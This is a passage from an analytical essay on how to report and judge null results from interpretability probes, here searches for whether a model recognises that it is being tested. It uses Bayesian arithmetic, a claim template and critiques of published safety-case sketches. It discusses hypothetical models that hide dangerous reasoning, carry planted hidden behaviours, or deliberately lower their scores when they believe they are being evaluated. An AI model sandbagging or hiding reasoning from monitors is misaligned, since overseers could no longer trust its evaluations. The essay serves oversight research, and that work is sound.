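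0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.68

With a prior of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, Bayes' theorem gives

P(present | null) = (0.3 × 0.316)/(0.3 × 0.316 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.12

If she had used the 95% from her control as the sensitivity of the whole search, she would have reported 2%.

Most of the remaining 12% comes from cases where she looked in the wrong place. These account for 63% of it, unreadable forms for 25% and ordinary misses by the probe for 11%. The table shows how far each improvement would lower the probability, starting from 12.5%:

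| What she improves | If she halves the gap to 1 | If she closes the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection of planted cases, now 0.95 | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Chance that her probes can read the form, now 0.9 | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| Chance that she looked where it appears, now 0.8 | 9.4% | 6.1% |

She should therefore spend any additional money on coverage. Reading more layers takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations, but each extra reading makes the cutoff stricter. Adding new kinds of conversation takes more labour but is probably more useful. In the high-stakes study, adding just 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance. An unknown trigger is harder to cover because she can't deliberately collect examples of it.

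She could instead train an activation oracle. If its misses were independent of the probe's, a null result from an oracle with 21% sensitivity would lower the 12.5% to 10.6%, and one with 59% sensitivity would lower it to 5.8%. She can't tell which figure applies until she tests the oracle on this concept, so she would have to run that control as well.

The 0.9 and 0.8 are judgements, and other experts may disagree. With 0.7 and 0.6 instead, the probability of presence would be 21%. The prior matters even more. A reader who started with a 90% probability of presence, which evidence from other models might justify, would still end at 75%.

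Publishing the effect on the odds is therefore more useful than publishing a single final probability. Her null result multiplies the odds of presence by 0.316/0.95, or about a third. For a reader who starts at 30%, the odds fall from 3:7 to about 1:7. Readers with other priors can do the same calculation.

### A template for the claim

The developer wanted to publish "The model does not represent whether a conversation is a test." The auditor could replace it with a form like this:

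| State | Her entry |
| --- | --- |
| What is absent | Usable information about whether the conversation is a test |
| For which predictors | Linear probes fitted by cross-entropy |
| Where | 8 of 32 layers, at the end of the first message, the last message and the final reply, plus the highest ten-token average |
| On which inputs | English conversations of up to 2,000 tokens, without tools, containing five kinds of sign that the conversation is a test |
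| Down to what effect size | Group means two standard deviations apart |
| With what controls | Found 95% of planted signals of that size, and a natural concept, whether the user is a beginner; 5% false alarms with shuffled labels |
| What remains uncertain | A 10% chance of an unreadable form and a 20% chance of having looked in the wrong place |

A short public version might read, "Linear probes found no strong signal of whether a conversation is a test, in the layers and kinds of conversation listed below." This wording makes clear that someone searched and that the search had limits. A weaker signal may well exist, since the controls covered only signals of at least the stated size.

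### Two published statements

In its article on natural language autoencoders, Anthropic reports that descriptions of Claude's activations showed signs of evaluation awareness on less than 1% of real usage by people who had opted in to training. The figures were 16% on a test of destructive actions and 26% on a coding benchmark. Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude almost never suspects a test in real use, though someone could easily shorten the first result to that.

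Several parts of the template are easy to fill in. The predictor is an autoencoder for one layer, and the places are 50 random tokens from each reply. The higher rates on tests are evidence that the method can detect something. But there is no minimum effect size, and the measure is suited only to comparisons.

If a suspicion occupies only 1% of a reply, 50 random tokens usually miss it, as in the earlier example. A measured rate of 1% would then mean a true rate of about 2.5%, even if the autoencoder detected the suspicion in every sampled token that contained it. A safer version would be, "In fewer than 1% of sampled conversations, a description of at least one of 50 random tokens mentioned a test."

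The other example comes from sketches of hypothetical safety cases that Anthropic published in 2024. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. Anthropic says that none of the sketches fully succeeds. In one, developers use sparse dictionaries to argue that a model isn't hiding dangerous reasoning. They steer features related to truth so that the model believes it is either in a test or in unmonitored use. If it behaves the same way in both cases, they conclude that believing it is being tested doesn't change its behaviour on that evaluation.

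The claim is that the model doesn't use a concept, so an intervention is the right kind of evidence. The sketch specifies the inputs by limiting its conclusion to the evaluation in question, and it requires the developers to validate the truth features in similar settings. But it gives no effect size, only the result that scores were not significantly higher when the model believed nobody was watching.

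Suppose the evaluation has 200 questions and the model deliberately lowers its score from 55% to 50% when it believes it is being tested. If the two runs are independent, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this drop only 26% of the time. The developers would need about 1,240 questions per run to raise the detection rate to 80%. They should choose the smallest difference that matters and use an equivalence test. Anthropic warns that steering might fail to convince the model, or might make it notice that something is wrong.

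The same sketch includes the claim that the developers would detect dangerous reasoning with high probability. The supporting evidence, also hypothetical, is that the dictionary method succeeds on three models trained to misbehave. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in three attempts are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37%, and showing that sensitivity is at least 90% would take 29 successes without a failure. Both figures depend on the trained models being a random sample of the ways a model could go wrong, which is one of the assumptions Boxo questions.

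The sketch deals more carefully with missing features. The developers would estimate how many training examples are needed to plant a hidden behaviour, and how many repetitions of a feature a dictionary needs to learn it. If planting takes 10,000 examples and learning takes 1,000 repetitions, a tenth of the model's training data is enough for the dictionary. If planting takes only 500 examples, even all the data may be too little. Anthropic acknowledges that this second case is possible.

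According to the sketch, supervised probes could also replace dictionaries in a broadly similar argument. Probes take fewer resources than dictionaries, but the developers would still need the trained models and the other controls, so switching would only slightly reduce the resources needed for validation.

### Questions for a judge

A regulator, or anyone else who has to judge a claim of absence, can ask:

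1. Does the developer claim that the model lacks the information, that certain predictors can't extract it, that the model doesn't use it, or that the model never computes it? Does the evidence match that claim?
2. Did the developer choose the predictors, cutoffs and smallest effect of interest before seeing the results?
3. How many searches did the developer run, and did it report all of them?
4. What did the same search find when the concept was present, and was that case as subtle as the real one?
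5. How many separate models or concepts did the controls use? A thousand replies from one trained model are still evidence about one model.
6. Which layers, token positions, languages and kinds of conversation did the search leave out, and could a trigger be among them?
7. If the developer relied on an intervention, what shows that it changed the intended concept?
8. How far does the null result change the odds, and would a reader with a higher prior make a different decision?
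9. If the claim is wrong, what would reveal the mistake after release?
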